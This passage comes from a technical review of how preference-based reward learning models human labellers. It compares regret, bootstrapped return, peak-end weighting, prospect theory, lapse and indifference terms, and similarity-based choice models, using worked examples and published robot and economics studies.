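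To see how much data each program needed, they divided the answers into equal parts and had both programs learn from each part separately. With about 180 answers or more, both programs always reached near-optimal driving, although the regret program usually scored slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret program reached near-optimal driving more often. They also tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same dollar amounts. The regret program did at least as well at every size of data set, and at two of the sizes the partial return program failed about twice as often.

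So on this task, a program could assume the wrong quantity and still learn to drive well if it had enough answers. But Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help partial return. With only the first batch, which was 79% of the answers, the partial return program scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret program scored 0.999.

This happened because the two segments in each pair of the first batch had the same number of moves before the run ended. Adding $2 to the reward for every move then raises both partial returns equally and changes none of the predictions. But it also turns a cost of $1 per move into a gain of $1, so the van earns the most by never arriving. The second batch included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, and these show whether an extra move is good or bad. When Knox and colleagues removed only those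 pairs from the full data, the score fell back to −12.7. The regret program doesn't have this problem, because a change that makes arriving a bad decision also changes the regret. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that partial return can leave the best behaviour undetermined even with unlimited answers.

The model with fitted weights predicted people's answers best, but in the same tests the regret model learned a reward that was as good or better at every data set size. Predicting choices more accurately evidently does not guarantee a more useful reward, at least when the differences in loss are this small.

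Regret is also harder to compute. The program has to find the best possible result under each reward function it considers, which means solving the whole task again whenever its estimate of the reward function changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by computing a collection of driving policies beforehand and using them to approximate the best result. This works on a map of 100 squares but is much harder for a robot arm folding laundry. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points to contrastive preference learning, which avoids the difficulty by using the regret model to learn the robot's behaviour directly, without learning a reward function.

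### What the labeller expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when the labeller has less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy make this their main objection in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), because one reason for building systems that learn from people's choices is that they may make better decisions than people can.

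Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Trajectory A takes one step, to the left edge of the grid. Trajectory B takes two steps by another route. A person who sees the left edge as a dead end will tend to choose B, although its total penalty for steps is twice as large. But a person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will choose A. If the grid doesn't wrap around, and a program that uses regret assumes the person knows this, it can explain the choice of A only by concluding that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

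Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

The formula resembles regret without the start value, but V is now the person's own estimate of how well things will go from the last state onwards, which may be wrong. The program learns the reward and this estimate together. In the treasure example, it would learn that the person expects good things to follow from the left edge but attaches no reward to being there. Similarly, a chess player who keeps choosing clips in which the opponent loses their queen may care only about winning. The program should then learn a higher V for positions where the opponent has no queen, rather than a reward for capturing it.

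The same answers can be used to separate the rewards from V. If two segments end in the same state, V(end) cancels, and the choice depends on the rewards alone. Pairs with different endings then provide information about V. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the separation works under fairly general conditions. The person's long-run wishes must be expressible as a reward function, and the person must compare two segments by imagining how each would continue and asking which whole future is better. Then, if a reward and an estimate V together reproduce all of the person's preferences between segments, that reward ranks long-run behaviour as the person would.

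Their demonstration uses simulated labellers on a grid of 25 squares. Two of them want the robot to reach the same corner, but one believes the robot can pass through the walls. The program recovered the same reward from both, despite their different answers. When no pair of trajectories ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. It learned faster when pairs shared an ending. The 50 people in the delivery study gave 1,812 answers in total.

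As evidence about real people, Marklund and Van Roy cite common sense and an observation by Christiano and colleagues that their learned rewards seemed to reflect future events. The delivery study offers some indirect support, because the end value had nearly full weight and the start value only half. But it can't show whether people use their own estimates or the true values. Its participants had learned the map and passed a test on it, so the two were probably close. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people's choices with the bootstrapped return. Testing whether people use their own estimates would require labellers who hold a false belief about what the robot can do, and a check on whether their choices follow that belief.

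### Striking moments and endings

Partial return also gives every moment equal weight. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The rule comes mainly from studies of people's own experiences, such as painful medical procedures, so it may not apply to watching a short robot video.

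If labellers did follow the peak-end rule, they would sometimes reverse the order that summed reward implies. Suppose the arm in one video holds the cup slightly crooked for ten seconds, at a reward of −1 per second. In another video, it holds the cup perfectly except for one near-spill in the middle, with a reward of −8. The sums are −10 and −8, so with β = 1 the usual model predicts that 88% of answers favour the video with the near-spill. Under the peak-end rule, the crooked video scores −1 and the near-spill video scores −4, the average of its worst reward (−8) and its last (0). The same sigmoid then predicts that 95% of answers favour the crooked video.

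Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a model that can learn such weights from data. It replaces the partial return with

weighted sum = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

The weights are positive, add up to one and depend on the whole segment, so a moment can gain or lose importance because of what happens later. Each reward r depends on everything in the segment up to that point, whereas the usual reward depends only on the current state and action. For example, an ant-shaped robot turning a corner can earn a different reward depending on where it came from. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, computes both the weights and the rewards. The weighted sum of the rewards goes through the same sigmoid as before.

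Kim and colleagues themselves answered between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per data set, for simulated robots that walk through mazes, hop, or lift objects. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and compared the results with those from the usual summed reward and from a model whose rewards depend on the past but have equal weights. The table gives average scores, except for the robot arm, where it gives success rates in percent.

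| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Usual sum | Past-dependent, equal weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage in the mazes is large. In hopping and walking, most of the advantage comes from one of four data sets, where the usual sum scored 11.6 and varied widely between runs. The models were about equal on the two walking data sets. Kim and colleagues also plotted the weights for two maze clips. The weights rose sharply at moments that a person would notice, when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

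However, better-trained robots are weak evidence about how people judge, because a transformer may simply be a better learner. Kim and colleagues ran the same tests with simulated labellers who always chose the segment with the higher summed reward. The weighted model did well there too, even though those labellers weighted all rewards equally. The two alternatives did considerably worse with human answers than with simulated ones. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the human answers contained something that equally weighted rewards could not express. But the simulated labellers never made mistakes, and they used the same reward that determined the scores, so part of the drop could also be due to human error or to people having a different idea of good walking.

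People and simulated labellers often disagreed. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the human labeller considered the direction in which the ant was heading, which the summed benchmark reward omitted. The human's judgment seems to reflect the value of the end state, which regret and the bootstrapped return add, more than a striking moment. The two explanations are easy to confuse because a labeller who gives extra weight to the final second and one who thinks about what will happen next would both reject the car that is about to hit the wall. To separate them, researchers could show segments with a pleasant last moment and poor prospects, such as a van that collects a coin at the end of a dead-end street.

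The labellers in this study knew robotics well, had designed the model and judged many of the clips in a few minutes. Kim and colleagues chose experts because crowdsourced answers can be noisy, and they suggest that others repeat the evaluation with crowdworkers. Still, the clips showed simulated robots in motion, so they are closer to real robot videos than a van on a map is.

### Luck and risk

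Each move on the delivery map had only one possible result. When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly, and people may judge either the decision or the outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket that wins. The partial return is high, although buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate regret from the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V(end) minus V(start). When outcomes are deterministic, this is regret with the sign reversed. When outcomes depend on chance, the two can differ. In one of their examples, a van can enter a tunnel and come out of another one picked at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that takes the tunnel and gets lucky has a good change in expected return, but it still has regret if the gamble was a bad decision. The answers from the delivery study can't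 show whether people use regret or the change in expected return.

People may not judge trajectories in one fixed way. A labeller who is asked only "Which is better?" is free to decide what to compare. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people or rewording the question can shift their answers towards a chosen quantity.

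All of these quantities use true expected values wherever chance is involved, apart from the bootstrapped return, whose estimate can be wrong. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, question this with a theory from behavioural economics, cumulative prospect theory. People who can have $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130 tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. In the theory, people distort both the rewards and the probabilities before they combine them. A gain R counts as Rᵃ and a loss of size L counts as −λLᵇ. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, so that large amounts count for less than proportionally, and a λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. A probability p becomes

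w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

where c also lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for gains and losses. When c is below 1, small probabilities count for too much. With c = 0.7, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. The distorted total then takes the place of the expected reward in the usual logistic or Boltzmann formula.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers, for example that the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 cars that accelerated. Participants answered one set of questions with an eight-second limit and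 another without one.

More people stopped than accelerated in every condition, including those with a 5% risk, where accelerating was the better choice on average. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket has an expected cost of $25. If the late fine were $40, a driver who went by expected cost would accelerate, but a driver who treated the 5% chance as 11% would put the cost of the ticket at about $55 and stop.

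The logistic model with expected reward cannot predict this majority at any noise level. It always gives the action with the higher expected reward a probability of at least one half, and it comes closest at β = 0, where it predicts that people choose at random. As with the pairs of equal partial return in the delivery study, the model fails because of the quantity put into the curve, and a different curve with its midpoint at one half would fail in the same way.

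It is less clear that distorted probabilities are the cause. Drivers may stop at a yellow light because they dislike breaking the law or fear a collision, and the dollar amounts don't include either. If so, the participants' reward differed from the one the experimenters wrote down. Kwon and colleagues report that the prospect-theory model predicted people's choices better than the logistic model with expected reward. But the prospect-theory model has five extra parameters to fit, and some of them could absorb a dislike of running red lights.

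The participants were also choosing their own action, and were often told the odds. A labeller who watches a video of a car getting through on yellow sees only that nothing went wrong. They have to guess how likely the light was to turn red before any distortion of that probability can affect their judgment.

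## Do wrong answers become rarer as the curve predicts?

The logistic model predicts how often people choose the worse trajectory from the difference between the two in whatever quality people judge. With β = 1, the error rate should fall from 12% at a difference of 2 to 0.25% at a difference of 6, and answers should split evenly when the trajectories are equally good. The curve may be wrong at both ends, because people sometimes press the wrong button on an easy question and may have no preference on a hard one. Robot studies offer little human data on either problem.

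### Slips on easy pairs

A labeller who looks away during one video, or confuses left with right, gives an answer that has nothing to do with the reward. Such an answer is a lapse. The simplest model of lapses treats a fixed share ε of all answers as coin flips:

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε) × sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)) + ε/2

Christiano and colleagues set ε, the probability that a person answers at random, to 0.1. Half of these random answers are right by luck, so the model's error rate never falls below 5%. Knox and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.1.

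Suppose a labeller picks the worse of two trajectories that are 6 apart in reward. The plain model gives this answer a probability of 0.0025, so its loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is 6.0. With the lapse term, the probability is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.052 and the loss is 2.95, about half as much. If the trajectories are 10 apart, the loss is 10.0 under the plain model and 3.0 with the lapse term. No single answer can have a loss above 3.0 when the lapse term is included.

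The lapse term has an even larger effect on how the program adjusts its reward. Under the plain model, a wrong answer on an easy pair gets nearly the maximum weight of 1. With lapses, the weight of a wrong answer shrinks as the pair gets easier.

| Reward difference | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, 10% lapses | Weight of a wrong answer, plain | Weight of a wrong answer, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
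| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% | over 0.99 | 0.04 |

In the plain model, it takes about 400 right answers on a pair whose rewards differ by 6 to balance one wrong answer. If the model includes lapses, the program treats the wrong answer as almost certainly random and hardly changes the reward. For programs that keep a set of candidate rewards, including lapses means that one answer can shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 0.95/0.05 = 19. In the plain model, that factor is about 400 if one candidate puts A ahead by 6 and the other puts B ahead by 6.

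This protection can backfire if the program has wrongly assigned a high probability to a labeller liking fast movements. It will then treat the labeller's correct answers as slips and give them little weight, so it would need several such answers to correct its estimate.

A lapse term also makes the fit slightly worse whenever the labeller answers correctly, because it lowers the probability the model gives to the right answer. On pairs that are 6 apart, assuming 10% lapses raises the loss on each right answer by 0.051 and lowers the loss on each wrong answer by 3.05. It therefore improves the average fit on those pairs only if people get more than about one in 60 of them wrong.

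### A lapse term in the delivery study

Knox and colleagues added a lapse term to all three models they fitted to the answers from their delivery study (summed reward, regret and fitted weights). They learned the lapse rate from the data, starting from 1%, 10% or 50%. To their surprise, each model's loss on held-out answers was the same to three decimals with and without the term.

Their result is weaker evidence against lapses than it looks, because the data excluded the 35 people who had preferred hitting a sheep at least once. In the model with fitted weights, each dollar of summed reward shifts the log-odds by 0.34, so the $50 cost of hitting a sheep shifts them by 17. The plain sigmoid then predicts about one error in 24 million answers, but 41% of the people who had passed the comprehension test made at least one such error.

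Lapses could explain this. Suppose each participant saw ten pairs in which only one van hit a sheep. If participants answered 10% of the pairs at random, 40% of them would choose the van that hit the sheep at least once. But some of the 35 may have misunderstood the rules despite passing the test, or may have stopped paying attention. A count of people can't distinguish these explanations, because it treats someone who slipped once the same as someone who chose that van every time. Either way, the remaining answers are weak evidence of how often people err when differences are large.

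The model also seldom predicted a choice with high enough probability for the lapse term to matter. With a weight of 0.34 per dollar, a $5 difference in summed reward gives the better segment only an 85% chance of being chosen. A 10% lapse rate would raise the expected error rate for such pairs from 15% to 19%, and a slightly larger weight on the reward would cancel most of that increase.

### When the difference is too small to notice

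At the other end of the curve, the plain model has no place for a labeller who sees nothing to choose between. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer, following a 1977 model by K. Krishnan. It has one new parameter, the indifference threshold δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P("equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities add up to one. When δ = 0, the "equal" answer has zero probability and the formula reduces to the plain logistic model. We can read the formula as a noisy judgement, in which the labeller's impression of the reward difference is the true difference plus a logistic error. The labeller answers "A" if the impression favours A by more than δ, "B" if it favours B by more than δ, and "equal" if it falls in between.

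Bıyık and colleagues used δ = 1 in most of their simulations, which gives these probabilities:

| Reward difference | Better one | Worse one | "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At a difference of 2, wrong answers drop from 12% to 5%, but right answers also drop, from 88% to 73%. Even two trajectories with equal reward get the answer "equal" less than half the time, because error often pushes the impression past the threshold.

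The model predicts that the share of "equal" answers, divided by the product of the shares of "A" and "B", is exp(2δ) − 1 for every pair, easy or hard. With δ = 1, the ratio is 6.4. Researchers could test this prediction without knowing anybody's reward, but one person would have to judge each pair many times. The test works best on pairs of medium difficulty, because wrong answers on easy pairs are too rare to measure their share well.

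*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) instead models the same answer as a position on a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer one trajectory) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). The labeller's intended position is proportional to the reward difference until it reaches the end of the slider. A normally distributed error is added to give the actual position. A three-way question is a slider with only three positions, −1, 0 and 1, and the labeller's answer is the one nearest to the actual position.

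With the amount of error that Wilde and colleagues assumed in their user studies, this model predicts that people say "About Equal" 85% of the time when two trajectories are equally good, compared with 46% in the model with δ = 1. When a pair differs enough to send the slider to its end, it predicts that people choose the better trajectory 92% of the time, say "About Equal" 8% of the time and choose the worse one about once in 100,000 answers. The 8% stays the same for larger differences. This model therefore also limits how sure the program can be, but almost all of the slips it predicts on easy pairs are "About Equal" answers, whereas with a lapse term half of the random answers are wrong.

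In both models, a small difference in reward is the only reason to decline to choose. People may also decline because they see no difference between the videos, because they see one but don't care about it, or because they find the trajectories hard to compare, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. Separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell", as in the delivery study, would help researchers distinguish at least some of these cases.

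### What to do with "same" answers

Researchers who offer a "same" button and then fit the plain logistic model can discard the "same" answers or, like Knox and colleagues, count each one as half a vote for each segment. The two methods give different results for the same labeller. The table assumes labellers who follow the threshold model with δ = 1.

| Reward difference | Votes for the better one, plain logistic | "Equal" answers discarded | "Equal" answers split in half |
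|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 81% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

For pairs 2 apart, discarding the "equal" answers gives a β of about 1.4, while counting half of them toward each trajectory gives 0.84. For pairs 4 apart, the estimates are 1.24 and 0.90. No single β fits both differences under either method, so a plain logistic fit would be slightly wrong even with unlimited data. Researchers who estimate how noisy people are should also report how they counted "equal" answers.

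Forced choices raise a similar problem. If people who would have said "equal" choose at random when forced to pick, their answers will match the last column. If they follow a slight preference instead, their answers could fit the plain logistic curve exactly. Showing the same pairs to two groups, one with a "same" button and one forced to choose, would show which people do.

Bıyık and colleagues nearly collected such data. In their user studies, participants always had to choose one of two trajectories, but also answered yes or no to the question "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" When the program selected questions by the older method of eliminating as many candidate rewards as possible, participants reported several pairs that they could not tell apart. The plain model can accommodate these reports by predicting an even split on those pairs. Bıyık and colleagues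 used the reports to compare two ways of selecting questions, but did not check whether the forced answers split evenly.

In simulations, they found that an "About Equal" option made learning faster, even when the program had to estimate each simulated user's threshold along with the reward. The simulated users followed the threshold model by design, so this result supports offering the option only if people behave similarly. Modelling indifference can also make learning worse. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked simulated users which feature had decided their choice and allowed them to reply "I don't know". For one simulated reward function, the program gave the true weights a probability of 0.016 after 40 questions if it ignored these replies. If it tried to predict when users would give them, and selected its questions accordingly, the probability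 was 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that the more realistic model interacted badly with their method of selecting questions.

### Studies with people

The table lists studies in which people compared the motions of real or simulated robots. Knox and colleagues' figures are for the participants who remained after exclusions.

| Study | Robot and task | People | Questions each | Possible answers |
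|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Delivery van on a map | 50 | 40 to 50 | Left, right, same, can't tell |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Simulated car, simulated throwing robot | 15 | 30 per task | One of two |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Fetch robot reaching past obstacles | 12 | 30 | One of two |
| Basu and colleagues | Simulated car | 10 | 40 | One of two, or skip; half the questions also asked for the deciding feature |
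| Wilde and colleagues | Fetch robot serving a drink | 18 | 40 | Slider, or one of two plus "About Equal" |
| Wilde and colleagues | Fetch robot serving a drink | 14 | 30 | Slider, or one of two plus "About Equal" |

Most of these studies compare ways of asking questions. Basu and colleagues, for example, learned two rewards for each participant, one from ordinary comparisons and one from comparisons with the extra question about features. Participants preferred the car trained on the second reward 74% of the time. This result shows which questions produce a better reward, but not how often the logistic model predicted people's answers correctly.

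Wilde and colleagues learned a reward from ten answers per participant and tested how well it predicted where the same person would put the slider on ten new, randomly chosen questions. The table gives the average logarithm of the joint probability that the program assigned to all ten positions, where higher is better.

| Learned from | First study (18 people) | Second study (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
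| Slider, program selects the questions | −29.7 | −28.8 |
| Slider, random questions | −36.2 | – |
| "About Equal" option, program selects the questions | – | −46.0 |
| "About Equal" option, random questions | −51.2 | – |

If these are natural logarithms, a program that gave each of the slider's 21 positions the same probability would score −30.4. The best results are barely above that and the others are far below it. When the program had learned from the "About Equal" questions, it predicted many slider positions with high confidence and was often wrong. But even a person who behaved exactly as the model describes would score only about −27 on average, because Wilde and colleagues assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a slider whose full length is 2. That figure assumes the person's answers stayed away from the ends of the slider.

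They had chosen 0.35 from 20 values between 0.05 and 1 because it gave the best predictions for three people in a pilot study. They write that such a high value suggests their model of people may be inaccurate. The error covers everything the model leaves out, including missing features and differences in how people use the slider. The test also used a slider model with normally distributed errors, so it doesn't show how well the logistic model would have predicted simple choices between two trajectories.

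Basu and colleagues estimated β directly in a pilot study with a few people. They first estimated each person's reward weights, then asked for comparisons in other driving scenes and searched for the β that made the answers most probable. β averaged 1.6 with ordinary comparisons and 5.65 when people also had to name the feature that decided their choice. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, the logistic model predicts 31% wrong answers at β = 1.6 and 6% at β = 5.65.

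If the logistic model were right and β described the person, this gap should not depend on which pairs the program selected, because the reward difference already accounts for how hard each pair is to compare. Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. When their program also asked about features, it selected pairs that differed in very few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare. Participants also felt that the extra question helped them compare the trajectories, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average. The exact values are uncertain because there were only a few participants and their true weights were estimates. But a factor of 3.5 is large enough to doubt that a single curve relates reward difference to errors across both kinds of question.

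### Asking the same question twice

Asking people the same question twice would separate several explanations for wrong answers. If each answer is an independent draw with probability p of choosing the better trajectory, a person gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². The plain logistic model with β = 1 predicts 79% agreement on a pair 2 apart and 99.5% on a pair 6 apart. If people answer at random 10% of the time, those figures fall to 73% and 90%, and agreement can't exceed 90.5% on any pair.

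Someone whose reward includes a feature that the program leaves out may choose the supposedly worse trajectory both times researchers show the pair. So if wrong answers on easy pairs change when researchers ask again, they are probably slips, and if they stay the same, the program's model of what the person wants is probably wrong. Researchers should repeat the pair late in the session or with left and right swapped, so that people are less likely to repeat a slip from memory.

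The driving, arm and delivery studies in the table were not designed to measure this kind of agreement. The delivery study has 1,812 answers for 1,245 different pairs, or about 1.5 per pair, and a second answer to a pair generally comes from a different person. When two such answers disagree, the cause may be a difference between the two people rather than inconsistency in either person's choices.

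### Why accuracy cannot settle the shape

A fitted model's accuracy is the share of held-out answers in which the person chose the trajectory that the model favoured. Any curve that rises with the reward difference and crosses one half at zero favours the trajectory with the higher reward. So for the same rewards, the logistic curve, the normal curve, a curve with 10% lapses and even a step from 0 to 1 all have the same accuracy.

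Suppose people choose the better trajectory in 80% of a set of pairs. If one model assigns that choice a probability of 0.80 for every pair and another assigns it 0.99, both are 80% accurate, but their cross-entropy losses are 0.50 and 0.93. The loss therefore depends on the curve, though a flexible reward function can compensate for a wrong curve, and it would take thousands of answers to detect the small difference between the logistic and normal curves.

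Researchers sometimes choose between these two curves on practical grounds. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) studied how people want a robotic leg exoskeleton to walk. Three people without disabilities wore the device and compared each gait with the one before, so they judged motions they had felt rather than videos. The method works with any rising curve, and Li and colleagues chose the sigmoid over the cumulative normal because "a heavier-tailed noise distribution improves performance", though they give no figures with this remark. The improvement is what we would expect if people slip, since the sigmoid allows for more errors at large differences than the normal curve does. But it may equally reflect how well the learning program handles surprising answers, rather than how people choose.

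Knox and colleagues come closest to showing the curve itself. They plot the share of people who preferred one segment to another against the difference in summed reward, and against the difference in how much each segment improved the van's position. They use the direction in which the shares change to infer what people judge. Evidence about the sigmoid would come from how steeply the shares rise and whether they level off below 100%. The only other curve they fitted to the answers was the sigmoid with a lapse term added.

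Detecting lapses would take far less data than telling a logistic curve from a normal one. Suppose experimenters teach people a reward, as in the delivery study, and ask 100 questions about pairs that are 6 apart, with β = 1. The chance of two or more errors is 3% under the plain model and 97% with 10% lapses. But the experimenters won't know β, and a plain sigmoid with β = 0.49 would also produce 5% errors on these pairs. They could rule it out by also asking about pairs 2 apart, where that sigmoid predicts 27% errors and the lapse model with β = 1 predicts 16%. About 100 answers at each of the two differences would usually be enough to tell the two models apart, if the experimenters don't exclude participants who get the easy questions wrong.

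Knox and colleagues have published their data, so others could group the delivery answers by regret and check whether the rate of wrong answers levels off. Each pair has so few answers that they would have to pool different pairs and different people, and pooling people who are not equally noisy changes the shape of the curve.

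## Does only the difference in reward matter?

The logistic model assumes that pairs of trajectories with the same reward difference are equally hard to judge. Pooling answers about different pairs makes sense only if this is true.

Suppose the arm carries its cup past someone sitting at the table. The labeller has the cautious weights used earlier, 1 for each 10 cm/s of speed and 3 for each 10 cm of distance, with distance now measured to the person. In the first pair, both trajectories pass 20 cm from the person, but one moves at 30 cm/s and the other at 10 cm/s. Their rewards are 9 and 7. In the second pair, as in the original cup example, one trajectory moves at 20 cm/s and passes at 10 cm, and the other moves at 10 cm/s and passes at 20 cm. Their rewards are 5 and 7. The rewards differ by 2 in both pairs, so with β = 1 the model predicts that the labeller will answer correctly 88% of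 the time for each pair.

Most people would probably find the second pair harder. In the first, the labeller only has to see which arm is faster. In the second, they also have to decide how much speed is worth giving up for 10 cm of extra distance, and they may not decide the same way each time.

If each weight varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half its mean, the labeller gets the first pair wrong only when the weight on speed falls below zero, which happens 2% of the time. They get the second pair wrong whenever the weight on speed exceeds the weight on distance, which happens 10% of the time. The average reward difference is 2 for both pairs, but the labeller makes about five times as many errors on the second.

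### Dividing by dissimilarity

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo linked the difficulty of a choice to the similarity of the options. For a given difference in value, people choose more reliably between options that are more alike. Economists have since developed this idea into a family of models. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) describes them as models in which the choice depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the options. The example with varying weights belongs to this family.

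Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a specific distance. For options with several features, they add up the value differences feature by feature, ignoring their signs, and divide the overall difference by this sum:

ratio = |R(A) − R(B)| / (|w₁ × difference in feature 1| + |w₂ × difference in feature 2| + …)

The ratio is 1 when the worse option is not better on any feature, and it approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. In the pair that differs only in speed, the ratio is 2/2 = 1. In the pair with a trade-off, speed contributes 1 and distance contributes 3 in the opposite direction, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5.

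A rising curve then converts the ratio into a probability of choosing the better option. Shubatt and Yang's preferred curve has two parameters, the error rate for pairs without a trade-off and a number that sets how the curve bends. The table uses an error rate of 5% and, as an illustration, a bend parameter of 2, so the share of correct answers is 0.95 − 0.45 × (1 − ratio)².

| Pair | Reward difference | Ratio | Correct, logistic | Correct, ratio curve |
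|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds differ by 20 cm/s | 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% |
| One 10 cm/s faster, the other 10 cm farther away | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 84% |
| One 20 cm/s faster, the other 20 cm farther away | 4 | 0.5 | 98% | 84% |
| Speeds differ by 1 cm/s | 0.1 | 1 | 52% | 95% |

The third row suggests testing the logistic model against the ratio curve by doubling every feature difference. This doubles the reward difference but does not change the ratio, so the logistic model predicts far fewer errors, while the ratio curve predicts the same number.

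The last row shows why the ratio alone can't explain how people compare videos. Nobody could reliably see a difference of 1 cm/s, yet the ratio curve places this pair among the easiest possible. Shubatt and Yang's participants read the features as numbers, so they didn't have to detect the difference by eye. A labeller watching a robot has to notice a difference before weighing it, and a model of their errors probably needs both steps.

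### Evidence from phone plans

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on choices between phone plans with two to four features, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte. Participants chose for an imaginary customer with a known budget and data use, and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan, so every question had a right answer. The study covered 662 pairs of plans, with an average of 37 choices per pair.

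Participants made errors on about 5% of the pairs with almost no trade-off, and about five times as often on the pairs with the lowest ratios. The relationship stayed the same when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost, and this result counts against the logistic model. On low-ratio pairs, participants also contradicted themselves more often when asked the same question again, and they felt less sure of their answers.

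Similar patterns appeared in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates. These choices are closer to a labeller's because they depend on taste, but an "error" here is only a departure from preferences the researchers estimated from those same choices.

The phone plan comparisons show that trade-offs make people less reliable even when everyone agrees on the goal. It is harder to say whether the effect is as large for robot videos. Comparing two plans is mostly arithmetic, and people who skip it will do badly on the pairs that require it. Labellers watching robot videos have no arithmetic to do. That could make trade-offs easier, because a quick impression is enough, or harder, because nothing specifies how much each feature should count. Torne and colleagues expect trade-offs to make robot comparisons less reliable too, and argue that short segments make the problem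 worse because two segments may come from different stages of a task. For example, reaching for a plate and setting it down have few features in common to compare.

The closest evidence from robotics is that Basu and colleagues estimated a higher β for pairs of trajectories that differed in very few features. The ratio would explain the higher β, but so might the extra question they asked about features.

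A direct test would be to teach people a reward, as in the delivery study, and then ask them to compare pairs of trajectories with the same difference in reward, half with a trade-off and half without. If the shares of correct answers were 95% and 84%, as in the table, the gap would be two standard errors with about 60 answers for each kind of pair.

### A test that works for any curve

Researchers can also test the claim without knowing the reward. Suppose a person usually picks A over B and B over C. If only the reward difference matters, the difference between A and C must be at least as large as the difference in either of the other pairs. The person must then pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B, and at least as often as they pick B over C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. It holds for any curve that rises with the difference, with or without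 lapses, so the shape of the sigmoid could not explain a clear violation.

Models that divide the difference in reward by a distance between the trajectories make a weaker prediction. If a person picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they must pick A over C at least as often as the smaller of those two percentages, apart from some details about ties. He and Natenzon prove that this condition, called moderate transitivity, is the only testable consequence of these models.

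Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that strong transitivity is logically equivalent to a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, a result they credit to Tversky and Russo. For pairs, this independence means that if people choose video A over C more often than they choose B over C, they must also choose A over any other video at least as often as they choose B over it. A program could check this by pairing each of two videos with the same set of other videos.

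*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports a violation of strong transitivity in an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If only the difference in reward mattered, they would have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Moderate transitivity holds, because 61% is more than 58%, so it looks as if chocolate and fruit are hard to compare.

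Si shows that these percentages could equally come from people whose preferences never change. If 58% of participants rank KitKat first and fruit last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% rank fruit first and M&M's last, and 16% rank fruit first and KitKat last, the three percentages exactly match those observed. In both data sets Si analysed, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain the violations well.

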